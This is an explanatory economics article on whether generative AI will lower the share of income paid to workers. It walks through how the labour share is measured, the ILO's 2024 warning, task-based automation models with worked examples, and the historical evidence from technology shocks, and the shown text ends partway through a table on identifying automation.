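# Generative AI and the labour-income share: the evidence for downward pressure and its strength

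## The labour-income share and the claim about generative AI

The labour-income share, or labour share, is the percentage of an economy's income that people receive for their work. It consists mostly of wages and salaries, but also includes employers' contributions to pensions and social insurance and, in most versions, what the self-employed earn by their own labour. Nearly all the remaining income goes to the owners of machines, buildings, software, land and firms, and is called the capital share. Taxes on production, minus subsidies, make up a small part that belongs to neither share.

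Economists long thought the labour share was roughly constant. John Maynard Keynes in 1939 called its stability in Britain and the United States "a bit of a miracle", and Nicholas Kaldor later included it in his list of standard facts about economic growth. Since about 1980 it has fallen in most large economies. In *Perspectives on the Labor Share*, Karabarbounis (2023) estimates that it fell by about 6 percentage points between 1980 and 2019 across the 27 countries with data that far back, which produce about half of the world's output. The fall matters for inequality because wealthier people own most of the capital, while income from work is spread more evenly.

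In September 2024 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, connected this decline to generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images or code on request. The ILO's *World Employment and Social Outlook* (2024) warned that the technology could push the share down further. The strength of this warning depends partly on how statisticians calculate the share and partly on which of several claims a reader takes from it.

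### How the share can fall while pay rises

To find the labour share, statisticians divide labour compensation by value added, which is what a firm or industry sells minus the goods and services it buys in. The value added of all the producers in a country, with taxes on products, makes up its gross domestic product (GDP). Dividing both halves of the fraction by the hours people work gives a more useful form:

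labour share = (pay per hour ÷ price of output) ÷ (output per hour)

The labour share falls whenever output per hour grows faster than pay per hour, provided both are adjusted for inflation with the same price index. Analysts usually adjust pay for consumer prices, since workers spend their pay on consumer goods, and adjust output for the prices that firms charge. If those prices grow at different rates, a chart of real pay against productivity will show a gap even when the labour share has not changed.

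The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), the US government's agency for labour data, reported that unit labour costs (hourly pay divided by output per hour) rose 1.4 per cent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while hourly pay adjusted for consumer prices fell 0.1 per cent. The second figure measures the change in what workers could buy with an hour's pay. The labour share depends instead on how unit labour costs changed relative to firms' own prices, so it fell over that year if those prices rose by more than 1.4 per cent.

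The ILO's global figures avoid the problem by using one set of prices. Between 2004 and 2024, the ILO estimates, output per hour worked rose 58 per cent across the world and labour income per hour rose 53 per cent. Suppose an hour of work produced 100 dollars of output in 2004. Workers received 53.9 of those dollars, since the global share was 53.9 per cent that year. By 2024 the hour produced 158 dollars and workers received 53.9 × 1.53, or about 82.5. Their share was then 82.5 ÷ 158, which is 52.2 per cent. (The ILO's own figure is 52.3; the difference comes from rounding in the growth rates.)

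The labour-income share fell to 1.53 ÷ 1.58 = 0.968 of its old level, a drop of about 3 per cent. The ILO puts the fall at 1.6 percentage points. At the launch, the ILO's Steven Kapsos correctly described the gap between the two growth rates, 58 and 53 per cent, as "a wedge of five percentage points", as UN News' *Tech progress, automation, AI, cut workers’ share of wealth* (2024) reported. Anyone who mistakes this wedge for the fall in the share will think the fall was about three times as large as it was.

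By the same arithmetic, income other than pay rose from 46.1 to about 75.5 dollars per hour of work over the two decades, an increase of 64 per cent, while workers' hourly income grew by half. The ILO estimates that workers would have had 2.4 trillion dollars more income in 2024 alone, in dollars adjusted for price differences between countries, if the labour-income share had stayed at its 2004 level and output had been the same.

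### What goes into the fraction

The oldest difficulty in measuring the labour share is self-employment. Karabarbounis gives the example of an Uber driver, whose receipts less expenses reach the tax office as a single sum that statisticians must divide between pay for the driver's hours and a return on the car. The crudest method counts only employees' compensation as labour income, which treats everything the self-employed earn as a return on capital. A second method, used by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, credits the self-employed with the hourly wage of employees. Karabarbounis prefers to assume that labour's share of a sole trader's income is the same as in the rest of the economy, arguing that there is no reason for production technology to differ between a registered company and a one-person business.

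How self-employment income is counted affects the trend in the labour share as well as its level. *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share* (Grossman and Oberfield, 2022), a review of the research, cites work by Michael Elsby and colleagues that traces about a third of the apparent US decline to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' method, combined with a drop in self-employed hours. The distortion is larger between countries. Poor countries have many more self-employed people, most of whom live by their labour, so counting only employees' pay makes the labour share appear to rise with national income. Douglas Gollin showed in 2002 that this pattern disappears once the self-employed are counted.

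A global labour-income share has to include the self-employed. The official definition, in ILO's *Indicator 10.4.1* (2024), adds their labour income to the compensation of employees and divides the sum by GDP. *The Global Labour Income Share and Distribution* describes the method, which uses household surveys from 96 countries to estimate the labour income of self-employed people from the pay of employees with similar characteristics. For much of the world, a good part of the numerator is therefore an estimate.

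The gross labour share is measured against GDP, which includes the income that firms must set aside to replace capital as it wears out or becomes obsolete. Subtracting this depreciation shrinks the denominator and gives a higher, net labour share. Grossman and Oberfield report Benjamin Bridgman's finding that the US gross share was at an all-time low while the net share was still within its historical range. Firms have been shifting their investment towards software and computers, which lose their value much faster than buildings do, so depreciation takes up more of GDP than it used to, and this alone gradually lowers the gross share. Economists who care about living standards tend to favour the net share, since nobody can consume depreciation. Karabarbounis defends the gross share for the study of production, because replacing capital uses real resources and because statistical agencies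 have to impute depreciation, with considerable error.

Economists also disagree about how to treat investment. The US accounts once classed software and other intellectual property as things that firms use up in production, like electricity. They now class them as capital, so spending on them adds to value added and lowers labour's share of it. Dongya Koh and colleagues rebuilt the US series on the old rules and found the recent share low but well within the range of the past century. Some economists would exclude all investment. Suppose an economy produces 100 dollars of output, pays 60 to workers, pays 20 in dividends and invests 20. The standard labour share is 60 per cent, but without investment it is 60 ÷ 80, or 75 per cent. Karabarbounis objects that the 20 dollars invested will bring their owners income later, and that the adjusted share would change if firms invested less and paid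 larger dividends while producing the same goods.

The other large choice is which sectors to include. Governments sell little of what they produce, so statisticians value it at cost, which is mostly pay. The labour share of the government sector therefore averaged 81 per cent between 1987 and 2021, by one of Karabarbounis's two industry measures. In real estate it was 9 per cent, because the accounts credit homeowners with the rent they would otherwise pay. A whole-economy share includes both sectors. The Bureau of Labor Statistics leaves out government, farms and owner-occupied housing and covers about three-quarters of GDP. Some researchers look only at corporations, whose accounts do not mix the owner's pay with profit. But Grossman and Oberfield report an estimate that business owners, responding to changes in tax law, relabelled enough income to take 1.6 percentage points off the corporate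 labour share, as much as the entire global decline since 2004.

The 2019 US accounts, which Karabarbounis reproduces, show how much the first two of these choices change the level of the labour share. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| How to count | Labour income | Total income | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' compensation over GDP | 11,448 | 21,521 | 53.2% |
| The same, with all proprietors' income added to labour | 13,002 | 21,521 | 60.4% |
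| Proprietors' income and net taxes on production left out, which splits them in the same proportion as other income | 11,448 | 18,487 | 61.9% |
| The same, after subtracting depreciation | 11,448 | 15,007 | 76.3% |

The labour share of a single country in a single year can be 53 or 76 per cent, depending on the definition. The direction of recent change is less sensitive to this choice. Karabarbounis calculates six gross measures for the United States, and all of them fall between 1996 and 2022, by 1.8 to 3.3 percentage points a decade. Before 1945, some of the six rise and others fall. At least for recent decades, a change in one consistent series is therefore much more informative than a level quoted without its definition.

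### The global series, and why the US figure does not belong beside it

The US labour share was 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest on record, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026). The newest global estimate, 52.6 per cent for 2025, is similar only because it is defined differently. The US figure covers the nonfarm business sector, whereas the global one covers all of GDP, including government and housing, and uses a different method to estimate self-employed income. As a share of all GDP, US labour income in 2019 was between 53 and 60 per cent, depending on how much of proprietors' income is counted as labour income, so it was probably above the global share of 52.9 per cent.

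Another reason to keep the world and national shares apart is that the world share is an average over countries, weighted by their output. If production shifts towards countries where labour gets a smaller share of income, the world share falls even when no single country's share does.

The ILO's September 2024 edition puts the labour-income share at 52.9 per cent in 2019. The share rose briefly in 2020, returned to its pre-pandemic level in 2021 and fell to 52.3 per cent in 2022, and the estimates for 2023 and 2024 are the same. Nearly 40 per cent of the two-decade decline came in the three pandemic years. The rise in 2020 was typical of a recession, when profits fall faster than pay, as they also did in 2008 to 2010. Between 2019 and 2024, the share fell by 1.2 percentage points in both Africa and the Americas but by only 0.2 in Asia and the Pacific. In Europe and Central Asia, it fell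 by 1.8 points up to 2022 and then recovered almost half of that loss.

Later editions have revised the estimates. In May 2025 the ILO (2025) put the 2024 share at 52.4 per cent, down from 53.0 in 2014. The UN Statistics Division's *Reduced inequalities* gives the newest estimate, a fall from 53.0 per cent in 2015 to 52.6 in 2025. At 2025 output, that fall is worth 196 dollars a year to each worker. Sodergren, Karkee and colleagues give the same two figures as the ILO's own data in *The world of work and the 2030 Agenda*. Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* charts the series from 2004.

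The timing has changed too. In the 2024 edition, the share fell in 2022 and was flat in 2023. In the newer account, the steepest drop came in 2023, at the peak of post-pandemic inflation, and the share has gradually recovered since then as wages catch up with prices, particularly in Europe and Northern America. Such revisions are normal for modelled estimates, but they limit what one can infer from the series. The total change since 2015 is only 0.4 of a percentage point, and a new edition can move the year of the steepest drop by one. Nor does the difference between the old figure of 52.3 for 2024 and the new figure of 52.6 for 2025 show a rise of 0.3, because the two come from different vintages of the data.

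For the claim about generative AI, the timing of the fall in the labour share matters more than its exact size. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. In the ILO's 2024 estimates, the post-2019 fall was already complete by then. In its newer estimates, most of the fall may have come in 2023, but prices rose faster than wages in many countries that year, which is enough to explain the fall without AI. The global labour share has risen slightly since then.

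### What the ILO claimed, and what others made of it

The 2024 claim is that generative AI "could exert further downward pressure on the labour income share" if historical patterns were to persist and governments did not respond more strongly across a wide range of policies. The next sentence begins "This is not a prediction".

The historical patterns come from a statistical estimate for 36 mostly rich countries, in which unexpected advances in technology between 2003 and 2019 tended to lower the labour-income share. The ILO gives two reasons not to treat this estimate as a forecast. First, nobody knows what type of change AI will bring or how large it will be. The estimates the ILO collected range from almost no extra growth to a rough doubling of the world's current growth rate of 3.2 per cent. Second, governments can steer innovation and share out its gains, so the past does not determine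 the outcome.

The claim is modest with both conditions attached, but they are easy to leave out. There are three versions to distinguish, because evidence for one may not support the others.

The ILO's analysis does not support the claim that AI has already lowered the labour share, although a UN News headline listed AI among the things that "cut workers' share of wealth". The ILO's estimates of technology's effect stop in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, and they cover technology in general without separating out AI. To establish the claim, researchers would need data from after 2022 showing that the share fell further where firms use AI more, and they would have to rule out other causes, which would be hard. Grossman and Oberfield conclude that the published explanations for the earlier decline, among them globalisation, market power and weaker unions, together account for it many times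 over. A plausible explanation involving AI would therefore be weak evidence that AI had lowered the share.

The ILO claims that AI would lower the labour share if it acts like past technologies. Whether this tells us what to expect depends on whether earlier technologies did lower the share and whether generative AI resembles them in the relevant ways. Evidence from before 2019 can answer only the first question, and the ILO does not claim otherwise. If AI turns out to be a different sort of technology, the ILO's conditional claim would not be refuted, but it would have no bearing on AI's actual effect on the share.

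*AI is likely to lower the labour share over the next decade.* This forecast requires judgements on the questions the ILO left open: how many tasks AI will take over from people, how many it will only help them with, how much new work will appear, how quickly firms will adopt the technology and what governments will do. None of these judgements follows from the historical estimate alone.

The forecast also needs a baseline, because "downward pressure" means that the share is lower than it would be without generative AI. Suppose the recovery in real wages alone would raise the global share from 52.6 to 53.2 per cent, but with AI it reaches only 52.9. The published series would show a rise even though AI had lowered the share by 0.3 of a percentage point. The share could also fall for reasons unrelated to AI.

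A forecaster also has to specify in advance whether the forecast is of the gross or the net labour share. If firms spend heavily on computers and software to use AI, depreciation will grow and the gross share will fall, even if workers and owners divide the income left after depreciation exactly as before. The net share would not change, so a forecast of a fall would be correct only for the gross share.

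## How automation moves income from labour to capital

To forecast the labour share, economists need a theory of why a new technology would shift income from workers to the owners of capital. Most research on AI and the labour share now uses some version of the model in *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019), which divides work into tasks that either people or capital can do. The older theory treated technology as a multiplier, so that a better machine counted as several machines and a better-trained worker as several workers. *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) points out that in this older framework an improvement in capital always raises everyone's wages. The older framework also cannot represent a machine taking over a worker's job.

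### From tasks to shares

*Automation* (Restrepo, 2023), a review of the research, introduces the model with the example of a car, which a firm produces by designing it, buying the parts, assembling them and welding them. Production requires many such tasks, and the firm gives each one to whichever input does it more cheaply. A payroll clerk who earns 30 dollars an hour and processes 60 payslips in that time costs the firm 50 cents a payslip. If software can do the job for 35 cents a payslip, including equipment, the firm switches, even if the clerk is good at the job.

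People and capital are perfect substitutes within one narrow task, but not in the economy as a whole, because people are much better than machines at some tasks and much worse at others. Acemoglu and colleagues also assume that every group of workers has some tasks that only its members can do, which rules out an economy where AI does nearly everything.

The simplest version also assumes that each task receives the same fraction of total spending, whatever it costs. If people do 60 of every 100 tasks, they receive 60 of every 100 dollars. The labour share therefore equals the share of tasks that people do, regardless of the number of workers or the wage. It changes only when tasks move between people and capital or when new tasks appear.

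In this model, automation means that capital becomes able to do a task that only people could do before. Offshoring has the same effect on domestic workers. If a US firm moves smartphone assembly from American workers to a robot, or to a factory in Vietnam, those workers lose the same tasks. A falling national labour share therefore cannot by itself show which of the two happened.

### AI takes over 4 points of tasks

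Suppose people do 60 per cent of the tasks in an economy, and AI takes over 4 of those 60 percentage points at a cost 30 per cent below that of the workers. The labour share falls from 60 to 56 per cent, a loss known as the displacement effect. The loss would be just as large if AI were only slightly cheaper than the workers or almost free.

The lower cost raises output. Money that used to buy 100 units of an automated task now buys 143 (100 ÷ 0.7). These tasks account for 4 per cent of spending, so total output is multiplied by 1.43 to the power of 0.04, a rise of about 1.4 per cent. This is the gain in total factor productivity, the extra output from the same labour and capital. It raises the demand for labour in the tasks that people still do, which economists call the productivity effect. Acemoglu's ten-year projection for AI multiplies the same two quantities, the share of tasks that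 AI takes over and the average saving on each.

The effect on wages depends on where the capital for the new tasks comes from. If the capital stock is fixed, firms have to take computers, buildings and power supplies from other uses, which raises the price of capital and reduces the gain in output to about 1.1 per cent. Pay per hour equals the labour share times output per hour. The labour share is 6.7 per cent smaller (4 ÷ 60) and output is only slightly larger, so pay falls by about 5.5 per cent.

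The result changes if investors will supply any amount of capital at the return they already earn. Competition makes firms pass on their savings, and capital owners earn no more per dollar than before, so the whole gain goes to labour, the only input in limited supply. Wages make up 56 per cent of costs, so a saving of 1.4 per cent of all costs lets pay rise by 1.4 ÷ 0.56, or about 2.5 per cent.

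| | Output | Labour income | Capital income | Labour share | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% | |
| After, with the same stock of capital | 101.1 | 56.6 | 44.5 | 56% | about 5.5% lower |
| After, with capital available at the old return | 109.9 | 61.5 | 48.4 | 56% | about 2.5% higher |

The bottom row shows how wages can rise while the labour share falls. Workers have 1.5 dollars more than before, and owners have 8.4 dollars more. Output per hour has grown by 10 per cent and pay by 2.5 per cent. But this outcome requires about a fifth more capital to automate 4 percentage points of tasks. Restrepo interprets it as the long run, after an economy has had time to accumulate capital at a constant interest rate. The middle row is a better guide to the first years, and the outcome at any date probably lies between the two.

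Without extra capital, and with a labour share of 60 per cent, a small amount of automation raises wages only if it cuts the cost of the automated tasks by more than about 80 per cent. A saving of 30 per cent is far too small. If capital is freely available, any saving raises the average wage. Much of the disagreement about AI and wages is about the size of the saving and the speed at which capital accumulates. In this simple version, neither affects the labour share, which falls to 56 per cent with or without extra capital.

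Acemoglu and colleagues prove the favourable result for any small amount of automation under three conditions: unlimited capital at a given cost, competitive markets, and constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling all inputs doubles output. They also stress that the benefit may be small. Acemoglu and Restrepo call technology that is barely cheaper than the people it replaces "so-so automation". If AI took over the same 4 points at a saving of 3 per cent instead of 30, the labour share would still fall by 4 points, but productivity would rise by only 0.12 per cent and wages by 0.2 per cent, even with unlimited capital.

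These are average wages, and workers who lose tasks do worse than the average. In the chapter's equation, a group's wage rises with total output and falls with the fraction of its tasks that capital takes over. If one occupation did all the tasks in the 4 points, its members would bear the whole displacement effect but share the productivity effect with everybody else. Some of them would move into other work and compete for tasks there, which would spread part of the loss to workers whose tasks AI did not take over. Acemoglu and colleagues call these ripple effects.

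The choice between gross and net labour shares also matters in their model. Firms use up capital in the same period they buy it, so the entire cost of capital counts as depreciation. Automation lowers the gross labour share but leaves the net share at 100%, because workers receive all income after depreciation. This is an extreme simplification, but real spending on short-lived computers and software has the same effect to a lesser degree.

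### The elasticity of substitution

The assumption of equal spending on every task is convenient, but it holds only when the elasticity of substitution, σ, equals 1. This elasticity measures how strongly buyers shift towards a task when it becomes cheaper. When σ is below 1, tasks are complements, and a cheaper task takes a smaller share of the budget. For example, a carmaker that pays half as much for welding does not weld each car twice as much, so welding's share of its spending falls. When σ is above 1, buyers shift so strongly that the cheaper task takes a larger share.

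If σ is 0.5 and wages and the return on capital stay the same, spending on a task changes with the square root of its price. The price of the automated tasks has fallen to 0.7 of its old level, and the square root of 0.7 is 0.84, so spending on them falls from 4 dollars to 3.35. Total cost is now 99.35 dollars, of which workers receive 56, or 56.4 per cent. The labour share has fallen by about 3.6 points instead of 4. With a σ of 1.5, the same calculation gives a fall of about 4.4 points.

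A low σ makes the fall in the labour share smaller but does not prevent it. Restrepo shows that when a firm or industry automates and wages are held fixed, the displacement effect outweighs the change in spending at every value of σ. If capital is freely available and wages rise, as in the bottom row of the table, the tasks that people do become more expensive and take more of the budget. With σ at 0.5, this shrinks the fall a little further, to about 3.3 points. Restrepo finds the direction of the effect harder to establish for a whole economy with many industries, because automation also raises the general level of wages and moves activity between industries.

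σ does determine the effect of later improvements. Suppose AI first takes over the 4 points at a saving of 30 per cent, which brings the labour share to 56.4 per cent when σ is 0.5. If the cost of AI in those same tasks then halves, no further task moves from people to capital, spending on the automated tasks shrinks again, and the labour share rises to about 56.9 per cent. With σ above 1, the second improvement would lower the share further. So cheaper AI lowers the labour share when it takes over new tasks, but may raise it when AI only gets better at tasks it already does.

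Restrepo uses this distinction to explain why firms that automate have lower labour shares afterwards, even though many estimates put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital (σ) below 1. By the older theory, cheaper capital should then have raised the labour share. But σ describes how firms respond to changes in input prices, while automation changes which tasks each input can do.

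### When AI is one more kind of capital

Many macroeconomic models do not divide production into tasks. They treat AI as a type of capital that firms combine with workers, so its effect on the labour share depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, Yango (2026) derives the exact condition for a common form of production function. More AI capital lowers the labour share only if σ exceeds 1. If σ is below 1, more AI makes labour relatively scarce, and labour's share rises.

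In Yango's model, more AI capital lowers wages only if σ exceeds 1 divided by the share of ordinary physical capital, a threshold of about 3 when that share is a third. If σ is between 1 and 3, more AI capital raises wages but lowers the labour share. Yango sets σ at 2. A 10 per cent increase in AI capital then raises output by 1.4 per cent and the wage by 0.35 per cent, with hours and other capital held constant. The labour share, initially 53 per cent, falls by about half a percentage point.

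Yango describes the condition that σ exceeds 1 as well supported, but the estimates in the same paper suggest otherwise. One survey puts σ between labour and capital at 0.4 to 0.6, and work using plant-level data puts it at 0.5 to 0.7. Only the estimate by Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, about 1.3, is above 1. Yango calls a σ of 2 conservative, which is true for the claim that wages rise, because a higher σ makes that harder to show. But a higher σ makes it easier to show that the labour share falls. With σ at 0.6 and everything else the same, 10 per cent more AI capital would raise the labour share by about 1.4 per cent of its level.

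All of these estimates concern machines, buildings and equipment in general. AI may well substitute for people more easily than a warehouse does, but direct estimates for AI are scarce, as Yango acknowledges. Until better estimates exist, a model that treats AI only as more capital will predict a fall or a rise in the labour share depending on the assumed σ. The task model predicts a fall whenever AI takes over tasks, but it does not determine how many tasks AI will take over.

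### Augmentation is not the same as new work

Three things could offset displacement. One is augmentation, in which AI makes people faster or better at tasks they still do themselves. An accountant who uses software to close the books in two days instead of four still does the accounting.

Augmentation has almost no effect on the labour share in the task model. If capital is available at a given return and the division of tasks between labour and capital stays the same, the capital share depends only on which tasks capital does and how cheaply it does them. Making accountants more productive changes neither. If the stock of capital is fixed and σ is below 1, augmentation slightly lowers the labour share because effective labour rises relative to capital.

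Technology that makes workers more productive can also lower their pay. If an occupation that earns 5 per cent of national income becomes 10 per cent more productive, with σ at 0.5 and no movement between occupations, customers want only a little more of its work, so the price of that work falls by more than the quantity rises. By the chapter's formula, the occupation's wage falls by about 8 per cent and everyone else's rises by about 1.7 per cent. In practice some people would leave the occupation, which would reduce the loss. Still, Acemoglu and colleagues have good reason to object to "augmenting" as a catch-all for any technology that works alongside people.

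Whether a use of AI counts as augmentation or automation also depends on how narrowly tasks are defined. Software that drafts a letter for a clerk to correct augments the clerk if the task is "letters", but automates drafting if drafting and checking are separate tasks. Under either label, the labour share depends on what firms pay for the software and what they pay the clerk. Counts of "automating" and "augmenting" uses of AI are therefore a poor guide to the labour share unless the tasks are narrow.

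In theory, new tasks always raise the labour share. Radiology became a profession because of advances in imaging, and ride-hailing work depends on smartphones and satellite positioning. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "reinstatement effect" for the way new work that people do better than capital puts labour back into production. Unlike augmentation, new tasks spread people's hours over a wider range of activities, so the price of any one activity does not have to fall.

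Restoring the labour share can take more new tasks than automation took from people. After automation in the worked example, people do 56 of every 100 tasks. If new tasks for people are added to the existing ones and each task receives equal spending, 10 are needed to bring the labour share back to 60 per cent (66 ÷ 110), because they draw spending away from the tasks people already do as well as from those capital does. Four would be enough only if they replaced tasks that capital did.

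New work has historically appeared on a large scale. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) reports an estimate by David Autor and colleagues, based on eight decades of US census job titles, that about 60 per cent of employment in 2018 was in titles that did not exist in 1940. The pace at which it appeared is much less certain. In the data of Autor and colleagues, titles added in the previous decade rose from 3.8 per cent of labour input in 1990 to 11.4 per cent in 2000. Jeffrey Lin, who compared different lists of titles, found a fall from 8.2 to 4.4 per cent over the same period. Some new titles are also only new names for old jobs, so a new title does not always mean a new task.

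There is better evidence that new tasks help the workers who get them. Acemoglu and colleagues compared 500 groups of US workers, defined by education, age, sex, race and place of birth, between 1980 and 2016. Groups with 10 per cent more new tasks had wage growth 8.5 per cent higher relative to other groups and hours per person 26 per cent higher, while groups that lost 10 per cent of their tasks to automation had a relative wage decline of 12 per cent. Because these are comparisons between groups, we cannot tell from them whether new tasks kept pace with automation in the economy as a whole.

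The effect on the labour share depends on the balance between automation and the creation of new tasks, which a model cannot determine. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the labour share falls while AI spreads, then settles at about 40 per cent if no new tasks appear, or about 60 per cent if they fully offset automation. The strength of this offset is an input to the simulation, so the 20-point gap shows how much the long-run labour share depends on that assumption. Nobody yet knows whether generative AI will create new work at the rate earlier technologies did, or whether AI will do much of the new work as well.

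### Who keeps the rents

The calculations so far assume competitive markets, where workers earn what they could earn elsewhere and firms pass on all their savings. Many jobs pay more than their workers could get elsewhere, because of union contracts, licences, or firms that pay extra to keep people motivated. Economists call the excess a rent.

Firms have more reason to automate a job when it pays a rent, meaning a wage above what the worker could earn elsewhere. Suppose a worker earns 27 dollars an hour but could earn 20 elsewhere, and a machine could do the work for 24. Automating the job saves the firm 3 dollars an hour, but the worker loses 7. The economy is 4 dollars worse off, because the machine uses 24 dollars' worth of resources to free a worker who then produces 20 dollars' worth of something else.

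*Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) estimates the size of this effect in the United States between 1980 and 2016. Automation displaced workers from jobs that paid on average about 35 per cent more than their alternatives. The lower cost of automated tasks would by itself have raised total factor productivity by 3 per cent over the period, but the loss of high-rent jobs offset 60 to 90 per cent of that gain. If firms use AI to automate well-paid professional work for the same reason, productivity will rise by less than the cost savings suggest, leaving a smaller gain to offset the effect of displacement on wages.

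That calculation holds the wage premium constant. If the worker in the example had accepted 24 dollars to keep the job, the task would not have been automated, but the firm would still have saved 3 dollars and labour's share of its income would still have fallen. AI can therefore lower the labour share just by being a credible alternative to the worker, and this effect would not show up in a count of automated tasks.

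Firms earn rents too. In the worked example, AI does 4 dollars' worth of tasks for 2.80. A firm with market power could leave its price unchanged and keep the 1.20 saved. If capital were available at the old return, wages would then stay the same instead of rising 2.5 per cent. The labour share would still be 56 per cent, but part of the capital share would be pure profit. If workers could bargain for the entire 1.20, the labour share would be 57.2 per cent. How firms and workers divide the saving therefore makes a large difference to wages but can undo at most 1.2 of the 4 points of displacement. To recover the rest, workers would need a claim on profits from tasks that AI did not take over.

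### Does a falling labour share raise wages?

*Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) makes the most optimistic argument about a falling labour share. It starts from the equation for pay per hour used in the worked example. A technology that lowers the share directly reduces the wage, but it may also raise the wage indirectly by increasing output. If the share is very high, people do many tasks that capital would do better, so lowering it raises output enough to more than offset the direct loss. If the share is very low, the direct loss is larger than the gain from output. The wage may therefore be highest at some share between these extremes.

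They prove that in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, this wage-maximising share depends only on capital per hour of work. The more capital each worker has, the more an economy stands to gain from automating further tasks. This result assumes that the stock of capital does not grow in response to automation, unlike the bottom row of the table.

Autor and Kausik then fit a production function to data for the United States from 1954 to 2019, and for Japan and ten European countries from 1995 to 2020 or 2021. In all twelve countries they find that the labour share is above the level that would maximise wages, with the smallest potential wage gain in Italy and the largest in Denmark. They estimate that a 1 per cent fall in the US labour share (for example, from 60 to 59.4 per cent) raises the average wage by 2.4 per cent.

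The US labour share fell by about 0.1 per cent a year between 1954 and 2019, which implies 0.1 × 2.4 = 0.24 per cent of extra wage growth a year. Autor and Kausik estimate that this accounted for 15.7 per cent of all real wage growth over the period. In the other eleven countries the labour share rose slightly, and they estimate that this slowed wage growth by about 6 per cent.

These numbers seem to conflict with the worked example, where a 6.7 per cent fall in the share with a fixed stock of capital cut wages by about 5.5 per cent. By the US estimate, the same fall would raise wages by some 16 per cent. The results differ because they depend on how much cheaper capital is than labour at the tasks it takes over. In the simplest case, with σ = 1, Autor and Kausik's formula gives the wage gain from a 1 per cent fall in the share as (labour share × ln k) − 1 per cent, where k is capital per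 hour worked and ln is the natural logarithm. US capital was worth very roughly 200 dollars per hour worked over those decades, and ln 200 is 5.3. With a labour share of 0.62, the gain is 0.62 × 5.3 − 1, or 2.3 per cent, close to the published 2.4.

However, the logarithm depends on the unit in which capital is measured. If the same capital is counted in thousands of dollars, k is 0.2 and its logarithm is −1.6, so the formula implies that a 1 per cent fall in the labour share cuts wages by 2 per cent. Autor and Kausik hold total factor productivity constant while the labour share changes, and the meaning of that assumption also depends on the unit. With capital measured in dollars, it implies that capital takes over tasks at about 0.5 per cent of what workers cost. Few technologies come close to saving that much, and the data on capital, hours and output give no reason to choose dollars as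 the unit.

The sign of the estimated effect depends on this choice, although the theorem does not. Both the finding that the share is too high in all twelve countries, and the 16 per cent figure, are therefore much weaker evidence than their narrow error margins suggest. To support the optimistic view, researchers would have to measure how much cheaper capital was in the tasks it took over.

Autor and Kausik assume a competitive economy in which the labour share falls because technology improves or capital accumulates. If it falls because firms gain market power or take rents from workers, they expect wages to fall too, with no gain in output to compensate. Their result concerns the average wage, so pay could still fall in some sectors. Income would also become more unequal as long as few workers own much capital. They mention Norway, which invests its oil revenue in a fund for its citizens,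 as a country where a low labour share probably does most people no harm.

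## What earlier technologies did to the labour share

The task model leaves open whether automation or new work has had the larger effect on the labour share. The historical record is hard to interpret because nobody counts automated or new tasks year by year. Economists instead infer technology's role from patterns in productivity, pay, hours and profits, or use a proxy such as patents. With either method, they risk mistaking other causes for technology.

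### The ILO's technology shocks

The ILO used Jordi Galí's 1999 method to identify when technology advanced between 2003 and 2019 in the 36 countries behind its warning. It fitted a model that forecasts productivity from recent data and treated the gap between forecast and outcome as a shock. Shocks have many causes. In a slump, for instance, firms keep more staff than they need, so output per hour drops, but it recovers once customers return. Galí's method assumes that only technology changes productivity permanently, so the ILO counted the lasting part of each shock as a technology shock.

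They then estimated what happened on average across the countries in the year of a shock and over the following four years. The results are for a shock of one standard deviation, which is roughly the typical size.

| | Year of the shock | Four years later |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 2.1% higher | 1.7% higher |
| Output | 1.4% higher | 1.1% higher |
| Hours worked | 0.7% lower | no significant change |
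| Employment | 0.4% lower | no significant change |
| Labour share | 0.3 points lower | lower, but imprecisely estimated |

Hours fall at first because output grows by less than output per hour. The ILO calls this disruption temporary because the losses of hours and jobs are statistically insignificant from the following year. But if output is 1.1 per cent higher after four years and output per hour is 1.7 per cent higher, hours should still be roughly 0.6 per cent lower. The estimates are too imprecise to tell whether hours recovered.

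Employees as a group still gain, with total pay 0.6 per cent higher after four years. Output is 1.1 per cent higher, so their share of it is about half a per cent smaller. If employees receive around half of GDP, the labour share has fallen by about a quarter of a percentage point, which means most of the initial fall has persisted. Both at the start and after four years, the labour share is about 0.15 of a percentage point lower for every 1 per cent of extra output per hour.

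The ILO used a labour share that counts only employees' pay, because the data that include the self-employed cover fewer years and countries and are partly estimated. With this measure, a technology that turns independent shopkeepers into supermarket employees raises the labour share even if nobody's income changes. The problem is small in most rich countries and much larger in poor ones, which are mostly missing from the sample.

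Galí's assumption is also open to question, because a lasting change in capital taxation or a move of labour-intensive work abroad can alter productivity permanently. Permanent changes are also hard to distinguish from slow ones with 17 years of data.

The results also do not show how much of the long decline in the labour share came from technology. Shocks are departures from a forecast, so good and bad surprises roughly cancel out over the whole period. The ILO in effect compared years when technology advanced faster than expected with years when it advanced more slowly. Attributing the trend to technology requires assuming that expected progress affects the share in the same way as these surprises do.

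### Separating automation from other causes

The ILO's economists did not distinguish between kinds of technology. Because the labour share fell after the average shock, they inferred that automation or something similar must have dominated. Bergholt, Furlanetto and Maffei-Faccioli (2020), in *The Decline of the Labor Share*, tried to identify automation separately, using quarterly US data from 1983 to 2018.

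They considered four explanations for the falling share and used a standard growth model to work out how each would affect pay, hours and profits. The table shows the patterns they used to tell the explanations apart. Each pattern goes with higher output and has to hold four years after the shock.

| Cause | Hourly pay | Hours worked | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | falls | fall | either way |
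| Weaker bargaining power of workers | falls | rise | either way |
| More competition among firms | rises | either way | fall |
| Better or cheaper capital goods | rises | either way | rise |

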